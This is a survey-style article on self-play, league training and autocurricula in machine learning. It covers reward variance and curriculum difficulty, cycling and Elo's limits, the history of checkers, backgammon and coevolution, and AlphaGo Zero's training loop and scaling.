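# Self-play, league training and autocurricula as sources of sustained capability growth

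## What self-play is and how its progress is measured

Self-play trains a machine-learning system against itself. In a game, the opponent is a copy of the learner or one of its earlier versions. In mathematics or programming, where there is no opponent, the learner solves problems set by itself or a copy. Researchers have used the method since a 1959 checkers program, and by 2026 they were applying it to language models. It is attractive because the task gets harder as the learner improves, whereas a fixed opponent or set of exercises eventually becomes easy. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo et al., 2019) introduced the term "autocurriculum" for a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another as they adapt to each other.

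### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, trying to collect as much reward as possible over time. A chess program, for example, observes the board, moves a piece, and at the end of the game receives a reward of 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, but "always throw rock" in rock-paper-scissors is also a policy.

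A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In two-player poker, one player wins the chips that the other loses. A best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents, so the best response to a player who always throws rock is to throw paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are at equilibrium when each chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability.

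Exploitability measures a policy's worst-case weakness as the amount a best-responding opponent can win against it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines it for n players as (1/n) Σ (bᵢ − uᵢ), where uᵢ is what player i earns now and bᵢ is what it would earn by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1, two players who always throw rock draw every time and earn 0. Either could earn 1 by switching to paper, so the pair's exploitability is 1. If both players choose at random, it is 0, which happens only at a Nash equilibrium.

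### Why an opponent that improves helps

The case for adaptive opponents starts with the variance of the reward. Suppose each attempt at a task earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and let p be the share of attempts that pass (for problems, this is the solve rate). The average reward is p. A pass is 1 − p above that average and a failure is p below it, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.01 when p is 0.99, and zero when p is 0 or 1.

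Variance matters because the usual algorithms learn by comparing answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several answers to the same question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none is better than average and the question contributes nothing to the update. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, or 99% at p = 0.5 and under 8% at p = 0.99. One can instead keep sampling until both outcomes appear, but *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 at p = 0.5 and about 100 at p = 0.99.

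Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) show in *LILO* that, for several standard algorithms and under some assumptions about the gradients, the expected improvement from one small update cannot exceed p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the model, where p is the model's success rate on the question. If that factor is equal, the bound at a 99% success rate is about a twenty-fifth of the bound at 50%. In the simplified model of GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the change in p per step is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), so learning is about 127 times slower at 99% than at 50%. Learning also slows when p is near 0. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient for an input vanishes when its rewards barely vary, even if the model is doing badly on it.

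A fixed set of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the learner masters it. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for language models, reports that the number of questions with a perfect score kept rising during training, so fewer questions in each batch had any effect. Keeping p away from 0 and 1 helps in practice. Foster and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics, picking the questions with the highest p(1 − p). The model matched the ordinary method's best score in 2.5 times fewer steps and finished with 21.8% on the test set, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary method. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the difficulty directly. On programming tasks that their model mostly failed, they gave it the opening steps of one of its own successful attempts, and on tasks it mostly passed, they made it continue from a failing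 one. A 14-billion-parameter model reached the baseline's level in half the training time.

The argument has limits. The bound limits how much a model can improve but does not guarantee that it will. Someone guessing fair coin tosses, for example, is right half the time, which gives the largest possible variance, but has nothing to learn. GRPO also divides each reward difference by the standard deviation, which, as Foster and colleagues point out, removes the dependence on p except at the extremes. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) found that a target success rate of one half worked best in its experiments, but notes that the theory does not prove this rate optimal. Zhu and colleagues likewise treat 50% as the point where the signal is strongest, not as a rule for a whole curriculum.

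In a two-player game, self-play keeps the learner evenly matched. Two copies of one policy that take turns going first must win equally often, so p stays near one half (leaving draws aside) however strong they become. The Elo rating, used in chess, is a number fitted to game results. It predicts that a player rated d points above another wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a player with an 800-point lead should win 99% of games. The slope of this curve is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero at such a lead. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows that a learner this far ahead of a fixed opponent gets almost no signal about how to improve. Self-play avoids this because the opponent improves along with the learner. Problem-setting has no such symmetry, so the difficulty has to be matched to the learner in some other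 way.

### Why beating oneself proves little

An evenly matched opponent gives the learner something to learn from, but does not guarantee that the learner keeps improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if each new version of the learner is the best response to the one before, each version beats its predecessor, but the learner only cycles through the same three moves.

| Version | Policy | Against the previous version | Against version 1 |
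|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always rock | – | – |
| 2 | always paper | wins | wins |
| 3 | always scissors | wins | loses |
| 4 | always rock | wins | draws |

Strength in this game is cyclic: each version beats the one before it, but the fourth version is the same as the first. Self-play relies on the implicit assumption that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Where that assumption fails, Balduzzi and colleagues write, a sequence of local improvements can bring "no improvement at all".

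Elo ratings hide the problem because they also assume transitivity. If the game includes enough luck that the right move wins only 90% of the time, a version that beats the previous one rates 382 points higher. Rating each version only by its games against the previous one then puts version 4 about 1,145 points above version 1 and predicts that it will win 99.9% of their games, although the two are identical. Including every pairing does not fix the ratings. Each of the three moves wins one matchup and loses the other, so all three get the same rating and Elo wrongly predicts 50% for every pair. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that ratings can fit exactly if and only if the logarithms of the odds sum to zero around every loop of three players. Here each of the three terms is log 9, so the sum is not zero.

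Strong Go programs also form such loops. The same paper compares two variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo with another program, Zen. One variant used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves. The value-network variant beat the policy-network variant in 70% of games, the policy-network variant beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value-network variant in 60%. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) gives an example in which Elo misranks players even without loops.

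The same problem can occur in biology. In *Experimental Evolution*, Greig and Ono describe an experiment in which Sean Buskirk, Alecia Rokes and Greg Lang evolved yeast for 1,000 generations, freezing samples along the way. The last generations outcompeted the middle ones, and the middle ones outcompeted the ancestors, but the ancestors outcompeted the last. The ancestors carried a virus that made a toxin and protected its host from it. Their descendants first lost the toxin, which was useless against immune neighbours, and then lost the immunity.

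Most games combine a transitive part, in which a better player is better against everybody, with a cyclic part, in which strategies beat one another in a loop. An agent's win over last week's version of itself could come from either part. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because it is entirely cyclic. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) remark in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that people almost never play it on its own to measure skill, since practice brings no sense of progress.

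### Three meanings of "more capable"

The most common measure of progress is strength against past versions, and its usefulness depends on how many past versions are included. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), following Thomas Miconi, distinguishes three kinds of progress in coevolution, which is evolutionary search where each candidate's fitness depends on other candidates that are also evolving. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against all earlier ones, and global progress is improvement against all possible ones. Nobody can test against all possible opponents, so researchers estimate global progress using opponents from independent training runs or from later in the same run.

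One kind of progress can continue after another has stopped. In the predator-and-prey simulations of *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019), predators under the standard algorithm kept improving against the prey their ancestors had faced until generation 130,000, but their performance against the prey of generation 150,000 stopped improving at generation 80,000. A plain version of coevolution showed neither kind of progress.

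A policy can also become more capable by becoming harder to exploit, but head-to-head results are a poor measure of exploitability. At the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the matches among the three best programs at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em were decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four competition programs, including the second- and third-placed ones, against a simple adversary that had access to the program's policy, tracked which hidden cards the program probably held, and looked one action ahead. The adversary won more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand from each program, while a player who folds every hand loses only 750. The least exploitable of the four had lost its competition match against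 a more exploitable one.

Exploitability also has drawbacks. No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to compute an exact best response, so researchers train or program an adversary and treat its winnings as a lower bound. If the adversary finds nothing to exploit, it may just be weak. The measure also separates players poorly in games that end in a win or a loss. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess program with a single fatal line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest recording how much training the adversary needed. Finally, a player with low exploitability may not take advantage of weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random cannot lose on average, but only breaks even against an opponent who always throws rock.

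Finally, "more capable" can mean better at other tasks, which is called transfer. A perfect poker policy has zero exploitability but cannot play chess. Transfer can be measured only with tests that were not used in training. Foster and colleagues, for instance, trained a model on competition problems and then tested it on college-level and Olympiad questions. Claims that self-play can lead to general ability depend on this kind of evidence, which neither ratings nor exploitability can provide.

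### Plateau, cycle and collapse

Self-play can fail in three ways, and the learner's record against its latest opponent may look healthy in all of them. In a plateau, training continues but performance on a fixed outside test stops rising. The win rate between copies is still 50%, as it was when they were improving. A plateau can be harmless, since two perfect players of noughts and crosses have nothing left to gain. It can also be a sign of what coevolution researchers call disengagement, where one side wins almost every game and neither side learns.

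In a cycle, each new policy beats the last one, but earlier strategies return and there is no overall progress. According to *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, the pioneering experiments with competing robots consistently ended in cycles after some real progress at first. Testing a new policy against a full archive of old versions can reveal a cycle. One remedy is fictitious play, which trains each new policy against the average of that archive.

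Collapse is worse than either, because performance falls as training goes on, or the tasks themselves degenerate. Tasks can degenerate in self-play on problems, which has two roles, a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. A verifier, such as a code interpreter or a proof checker, checks the answers. If the proposer learns to earn reward with trivial or meaningless tasks, the solver can get worse too.

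The question is whether adaptive opponents and self-generated problems keep producing new capability where training on fixed tasks stalls, or whether self-play also levels off, cycles through the same strategies or breaks down. A related question is which conditions lead to each outcome.

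## Checkers, backgammon and coevolution, 1959 to 2001

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote one of the first programs to learn a game by playing against itself. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. The score was a weighted sum of 16 board features, such as mobility, plus a fixed term for the difference in pieces. The program chose the 16 features from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied, and it also chose their weights.

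Looking ahead makes a score more reliable, so the program learned by comparing, after each move, the score it had given its previous position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. If the later score was higher, the features that had favoured the earlier position gained weight and those against it lost weight. In self-play, a version called Alpha learned this way while its opponent, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After Alpha had failed to win three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck.

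In a first series of 28 games against Beta, Alpha won three of the first seven, six of the second seven, five of the third seven and only two of the last seven. Its human opponents saw steady improvement over the same period. They found the program tricky but beatable after about 20 games and better than average by the end. Alpha's record against Beta did not show this improvement because Beta was improving too.

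Learning was also unstable. At least 20 features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them came back with the opposite sign. For a second series, Samuel introduced new features a quarter as often and let Beta copy Alpha only after Alpha had won a majority of games. Alpha then won 18 games, lost four and drew six. The two series are hard to compare because a programming error disabled the copying for part of the second.

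Samuel also noticed that the method could collapse. A program trained only to make its earlier scores agree with its later ones can succeed by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. The fixed term for pieces prevented this.

Samuel reports in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that this kind of learning soon reached a plateau, which he attributes to the hand-written list of features. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his postal games against the program and drew one hurried game over the board. A stronger practice opponent would not have removed this limit, because the program could not represent anything about a position that the features left out.

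### TD-Gammon

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) trained a neural network, which can form its own features, to play backgammon. In this dice game, two players race their pieces round a board and can send each other's pieces back. The network estimated the likely result from any given position. It played both sides, each time making the move that led to the position it rated best. Its weights were random at first, so early games could last thousands of moves.

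Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the change in the network's weights w after move t as

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t.

Yₜ is the network's estimate at move t, α sets the size of the step, and ∇Yₖ is the direction to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k. Suppose the network estimates a 50% chance of winning, then 60% a move later. The update raises the estimate for the earlier position. It also raises the estimates for the positions before that, with each gradient multiplied by λ for every move further back. If λ is 0.7, the gradient is multiplied by 0.7 for the position one move further back and by 0.49 for the one before it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so the estimates cannot satisfy the rule just by matching each other.

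Tesauro had built Neurogammon, a neural network trained on expert games, which won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. A self-play network given only the raw board matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, the self-play network became much stronger than Neurogammon. Because both programs now had the same features, this is good evidence that self-play works better than training on a fixed set of examples, although their learning rules also differed.

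*Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, lists the results of successive versions of TD-Gammon. It gives 300,000 training games for the first version, while Tesauro gives 200,000.

| Version | Self-play games | Opponents | Result | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 300,000 | other programs | level with the best | – |
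| 1.0 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and others | −13 in 51 games | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | various grandmasters | −7 in 38 games | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | −1 in 40 games | −0.03 |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Kazaros | +6 in 20 games | +0.30 |

Some of the improvement came from deeper search rather than self-play. Version 2.0 looked further ahead when choosing moves, and version 3.0 further still. The matches were also short for a game with so much luck. For example, an earlier program, BKG, won a short match against the world champion in 1979, but the former champion Bill Robertie later estimated that BKG would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points per game to the best humans.

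Stronger evidence comes from individual moves, which analysts can test by playing a position out thousands of times with different dice. For 30 years, experts had played opening rolls such as 2-1 by moving a piece to a valuable but exposed point. TD-Gammon instead advanced one of its rearmost pieces. The tests showed that this move was better, which neither the program's author nor the experts had known, and tournament players soon switched to it.

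### The role of the dice

Tesauro thought the dice were part of the explanation. They take the learner into a wide range of positions. In a game without chance, a program that plays itself may explore only a narrow range and develop a bad strategy that works against itself. Dice, together with the rule that pieces move only forwards unless hit, also ensure that even random players eventually finish a game. Finally, dice smooth the function the program has to learn, since a small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only a little, whereas in chess it can turn a win into a loss.

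Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a network without Tesauro's learning rule. Their first champion was a network whose weights were all zero. In each round, they made a challenger by adding small random changes to the champion's weights. If the challenger won most of a handful of games, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. The step was small because a poor player can win a few games of backgammon by luck. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark program that Tesauro had released.

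Such a crude method would be expected to get stuck. Pollack and Blair describe self-play as a "meta-game" in which the learner is both teacher and student, and the two roles can settle into a pattern of poor play. In a game without dice, two copies might draw the same dull game every time, and neither would gain by changing. Backgammon makes this difficult because it has no draws, the dice keep changing the positions, and the player who is behind can often still win. Pollack and Blair concluded that TD-Gammon owed its success more to the game and the coevolutionary set-up than to temporal-difference learning.

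Tesauro showed in his reply, *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, that his 1992 networks did substantially better against Pubeval than the hill-climbing player. He suggested that hill-climbing had learned only a linear approximation, in which each feature of the board has the same value whatever else is on the board. He had earlier reported that TD-Gammon also learned a linear strategy first, and that this strategy already beat typical human beginners. The two positions are therefore compatible. Backgammon may let even a weak method improve through self-play, while the learning rule determines how much it improves.

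### Evolving against evolving opponents

Pollack and Blair's method was a minimal form of evolutionary search, which usually keeps a population of candidates, copies the best ones and changes the copies at random. *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) used evolutionary search to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers at two positions in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort every possible list with as few comparisons as one can. For lists of 16 numbers, the best human design, which Milton Green found in 1969, needs 60 comparisons.

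Hillis first scored networks by how many test lists they sorted correctly. Most networks soon sorted most lists, so the tests no longer separated good networks from slightly better ones, and the best result needed 65 comparisons. He then evolved the tests as well. These "parasites" were small sets of lists that scored points when a network failed to sort them, so the tests kept shifting towards the networks' current weaknesses. The best network now needed 61 comparisons, still slightly more than Green's. Hillis had also given the networks a head start by starting them with the 32 opening comparisons shared by the best known designs.

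In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*, Sims (1994) evolved the bodies and control systems of simulated creatures together by having the creatures compete. Two creatures started on either side of a cube and tried to take control of it. If they finished at distances d₁ and d₂ from the cube, the first scored 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂), so it gained both by reaching the cube and by keeping its rival away. Some creatures grabbed the cube, some covered it with their bodies and others pushed their opponents aside. Very tall creatures could win just by falling on the cube, so Sims made taller creatures start further back.

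The experiment produced a variety of strategies that nobody had designed, but its scores could not measure progress. The two creatures' scores always add up to 2, so the average is 1 whether both are clumsy or both are skilful.

### How coevolution fails

By the late 1990s, researchers had named several ways coevolution could fail. The most familiar was cycling, which Simione and Nolfi (2019), reviewing earlier experiments, call the most common outcome. Another was disengagement, also called "loss of gradient", in which one side always wins, so selection cannot distinguish better individuals from worse ones. A population can also forget, losing an ability that its current opponents do not test.

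Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack (1998) described another failure, the "mediocre stable state", in which both sides stop improving while their play is still poor. It differs from a cycle because nothing changes, and from disengagement because both sides may be scoring well. Suppose one network produces a string of bits, another predicts it, and both earn points for correct predictions. They can both get the maximum score with an endless string of ones. If only the predictor earns points for being right, the producer may become too hard to predict, and the predictor then learns nothing. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) describes the difficulty as finding a balance between the collapse of one side and an equilibrium in which neither innovates.

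In a complicated game, it is hard to tell which failure has occurred, because nobody knows how good the players are. Richard Watson and Pollack (2001) therefore invented games in which each player is a number, or a pair of numbers, and higher is better. The computer stores each number as a string of bits, and the number is how many of them are ones. Random changes usually lower a high number. If 90 of 100 bits are ones, flipping a random bit lowers the number nine times out of ten.

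In the simplest game, members of two populations play each other and the higher number wins. If every member of one population is above 80 and every member of the other is below 70, the first population wins every game. Selection then has no effect on either population, and random changes lower the numbers until the populations overlap again. This is called loss of gradient, and it happens even though strength in the game is perfectly transitive.

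When each player has two numbers, the rules can also cause forgetting. Suppose the number on which the players differ most decides the game. A population that is 40 points ahead on the first number wins on that number alone, so selection no longer maintains the second, which decays. Watson and Pollack call this "focusing on the wrong thing".

A third version compares the players on the number where they are closest. A series of wins can then make a player worse.

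| Version | Numbers | Against the previous version | Against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 11, 5 | wins, 11 to 10 | wins, 11 to 10 |
| 3 | 4, 6 | wins, 6 to 5 | loses, 6 to 10 |
| 4 | 5, 3 | wins, 5 to 4 | loses, 5 to 10 |

Each version beats the one before it, yet version 4 is worse than version 1 on both numbers. In rock-paper-scissors the learner at least returns to where it started, but here it can get worse with every win. This can happen without neural networks or complicated rules, so a better learning algorithm would not necessarily prevent it.

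### Early remedies

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew (1997) proposed keeping a "hall of fame" of the best individual from each generation and testing new candidates against a sample of it as well as against current opponents. In the example above, versions 3 and 4 would lose to version 1, making it harder for them to replace it. Rosin and Belew also changed the scoring so that the candidates that beat an opponent split one point equally. If ten candidates beat the same opponent, each gets a tenth of a point, while a candidate that alone beats another opponent gets the whole point. This protects unusual abilities that a simple count of wins would discard. They tested their methods on Nim and three-dimensional noughts and crosses.

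Later methods built on the hall of fame at a larger scale, including the leagues of past opponents used for StarCraft II. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* applies a similar idea by having language models write programs that must defeat a growing set of earlier ones.

An archive has drawbacks, however. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano (1998) evolved predator and prey robots with and without one. With the archive, later robots were better at beating their ancestors' opponents, but in some cases they lost to robots that had evolved without it. Nolfi and Floreano also argued that a simple strategy that is easy to change can be better for a population than a complex one that works against every opponent. An archive does not fix loss of gradient either, since old opponents that every candidate beats provide no information for selection.

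Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller (1995) used past opponents to measure progress. After a run of simulated pursuit and evasion, they played the best individual of each generation against the best opponent of every earlier generation. They plotted the results as a grid, in which later individuals beat all earlier opponents if progress is steady, and wins and losses form bands if there is cycling. A run of 1,000 generations needs about 500,000 pairings. The test shows only historical progress, since all opponents come from the same run.

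Evidence from other games was mixed. In 1995 Tesauro cited an Othello network that had beaten a fairly strong conventional program and early work on Go, but he expected games without dice to need some artificial source of randomness. Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel (2001) evolved neural networks that reached expert level at checkers. Backgammon was still the outstanding success in 2001, and researchers disagreed about how much of that success was due to the game itself. Ebner, Watson and Alexander wrote in *Co-evolutionary dynamics on a deformable landscape* that the field had yet to establish the necessary and sufficient conditions for a continuing arms race, so nobody could reliably predict where else self-play would work. Top-level Go remained out of reach until 2016, when AlphaGo, which combined search with networks trained on human games and self-play, beat the leading professional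 Lee Sedol. A year later, AlphaGo Zero did without the human games.

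## AlphaGo Zero and its successors, where search guides self-play

Before AlphaGo, self-play had not worked well in Go. NeuroGo and RLGO, which learned by playing against themselves, reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo became much stronger, but it learned partly from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random play with little more than the rules.

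Samuel's checkers program and TD-Gammon learned to score positions and used the scores to choose moves. The main change in AlphaGo Zero was that its network also learned to predict which moves a search would choose. As the network improves, the search it guides gets stronger and gives it better moves to imitate.

### The training loop

The network takes in the current position and the seven before it, and gives two outputs. The first, p, is a probability for each possible move. The second, v, estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

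Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition is called a simulation. It starts from the current position and keeps following the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k P(s, a) √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried move a in position s, Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions it reached that way, P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, and k is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the choice eventually depends on the average value. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program updates the averages of all the moves that led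 there.

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then turned the visit counts N(s, a) into new probabilities π(a), proportional to N(s, a)^(1/τ). For the first 30 moves of a training game τ was 1, so a move with twice the visits got twice the probability. After that τ was close to 0, and the most-visited move got almost all of the probability. The program also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter. Tesauro had expected games without dice to need an artificial source of randomness, which the noise and the early setting of τ provided.

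The program chose moves for both sides in this way until the game ended. Each position then became a training example with two targets: the search probabilities π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. The second adds up π log p over all the moves and is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The third discourages large weights, and c is a small constant.

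AlphaGo Zero trained on its latest 500,000 self-play games. Every 1,000 updates, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. It had to win more than 55% of them to replace that network in generating self-play games.

### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search runs 100 simulations, with k = 1 and no added noise. It tries A first because A has the highest probability, but the positions after B turn out to be better, so B gets most of the visits.

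| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Exploration term | Total | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 24 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.30 | 75 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

For example, move A's exploration term is 0.6 × √100 / (1 + 24) = 0.24. The totals end up close together because the search always picks the move with the highest total, and each visit lowers that move's exploration term.

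Suppose the network estimated the value of this position as 0.1, and the player to move went on to win. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second term is −(0.24 log 0.6 + 0.75 log 0.3 + 0.01 log 0.1), or about 1.05 with natural logarithms. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.60 if the network's probabilities matched the targets. Training on this example therefore makes B more likely, makes A and C less likely, and raises the estimated value.

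The target for B would still be 0.75 if the player had lost the game. A program that learns only from results has to work out which of its many moves helped or hurt, while AlphaGo Zero gets a separate target for every move in every position. But if the search returned the same probabilities as the network, the second term would not change the network's choice of moves.

### Results in Go

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match, using four of Google's TPU chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48.

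For the second run, Silver and colleagues doubled the main part of the network from 20 blocks of layers to 40 and trained it for about 40 days, on 29 million games. Its strongest opponent was AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and also had hand-designed features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament with five seconds per move, which gave these ratings:

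| Program | Elo rating | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | – |

Without search, the network played the move with the highest probability. Search added 2,130 Elo points, a gap at which the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000. Even so, the network alone was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had beaten the European champion. Training had given the network much of the benefit of earlier searches.

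To compare self-play with human data, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. This network was stronger at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network still predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, against 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training, but the self-play network was better at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

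This is evidence that self-play can pass the point where learning from a fixed set of games stalls. It doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent, because the human-trained network learned from single moves by amateurs, while the self-play network learned from the full results of a search. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the gains over earlier versions mainly to the new algorithm, but the network's design also mattered. When Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same stored self-play games, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the move and value predictions in one network added about 600 more.

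### Chess and shogi

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They trained a separate network for each game with almost the same settings. AlphaZero passed the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and the champion shogi program, Elmo, in less than two. These times depended on 5,000 TPUs generating games in parallel.

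| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero mastered chess even though the game lacks the dice that Tesauro thought had helped TD-Gammon. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### Why training did not go in circles

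Earlier research had suggested that a program trained through self-play might oscillate between strategies or forget what it had learned. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero did neither during its three-day training run and that its strength rose smoothly.

Silver and colleagues credit search with making AlphaGo Zero's learning stable. A tree search examines the opponent's replies, so a trick that works only against a bad reply loses value once the search finds a better one. The ratings show that search chooses much better moves than the network alone. But it is a conjecture that search prevented oscillation, because Silver and colleagues did not train a comparable program without it. The large store of recent games may also have helped, as may the rule that a new network had to win more than 55% of its games against the current best network to replace it. AlphaZero later dropped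 this rule and generated games with its latest network, so the rule, at least, was not essential.

Perfect information may also have helped keep AlphaGo Zero's training stable, though this is an inference. In Go, both players see the whole board. For any finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect information and no chance, one can in principle work backwards from the final positions to find the correct result and a best move in every position. The best policy therefore never needs to be random, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Cycles can still occur among imperfect players, such as the loop between two AlphaGo variants and Zen.

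Strength in Go may be largely transitive. AlphaGo Zero kept improving against opponents from outside its own run, which would be hard to explain if it had only been cycling. Its Elo curve cannot confirm transitivity, because Elo ratings assume it. Silver and colleagues also included results against human players in the ratings because self-play had inflated them. Transitivity therefore remains partly a conjecture, and trained adversaries have since beaten strong Go programs, including the one attacked in *Adversarial policies in Go*.

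### How strength grows with computing power

AlphaGo Zero's gains slowed over time. In the 40-day run, it reached AlphaGo Master's level after about 21 days and finished 327 Elo points above it. In smaller games, researchers can measure this slowdown and check whether improvement stops at perfect play.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, small enough for another program, MoHex, to play perfectly. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. At that rate, a model trained with twice its opponent's computation wins about 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two-thirds. Ratings stopped rising at perfect play, and the best models won about half their games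 against MoHex.

Larger boards were predictably harder, with each extra row and column multiplying the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. Jones also found that a program given ten times as much training could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search computation.

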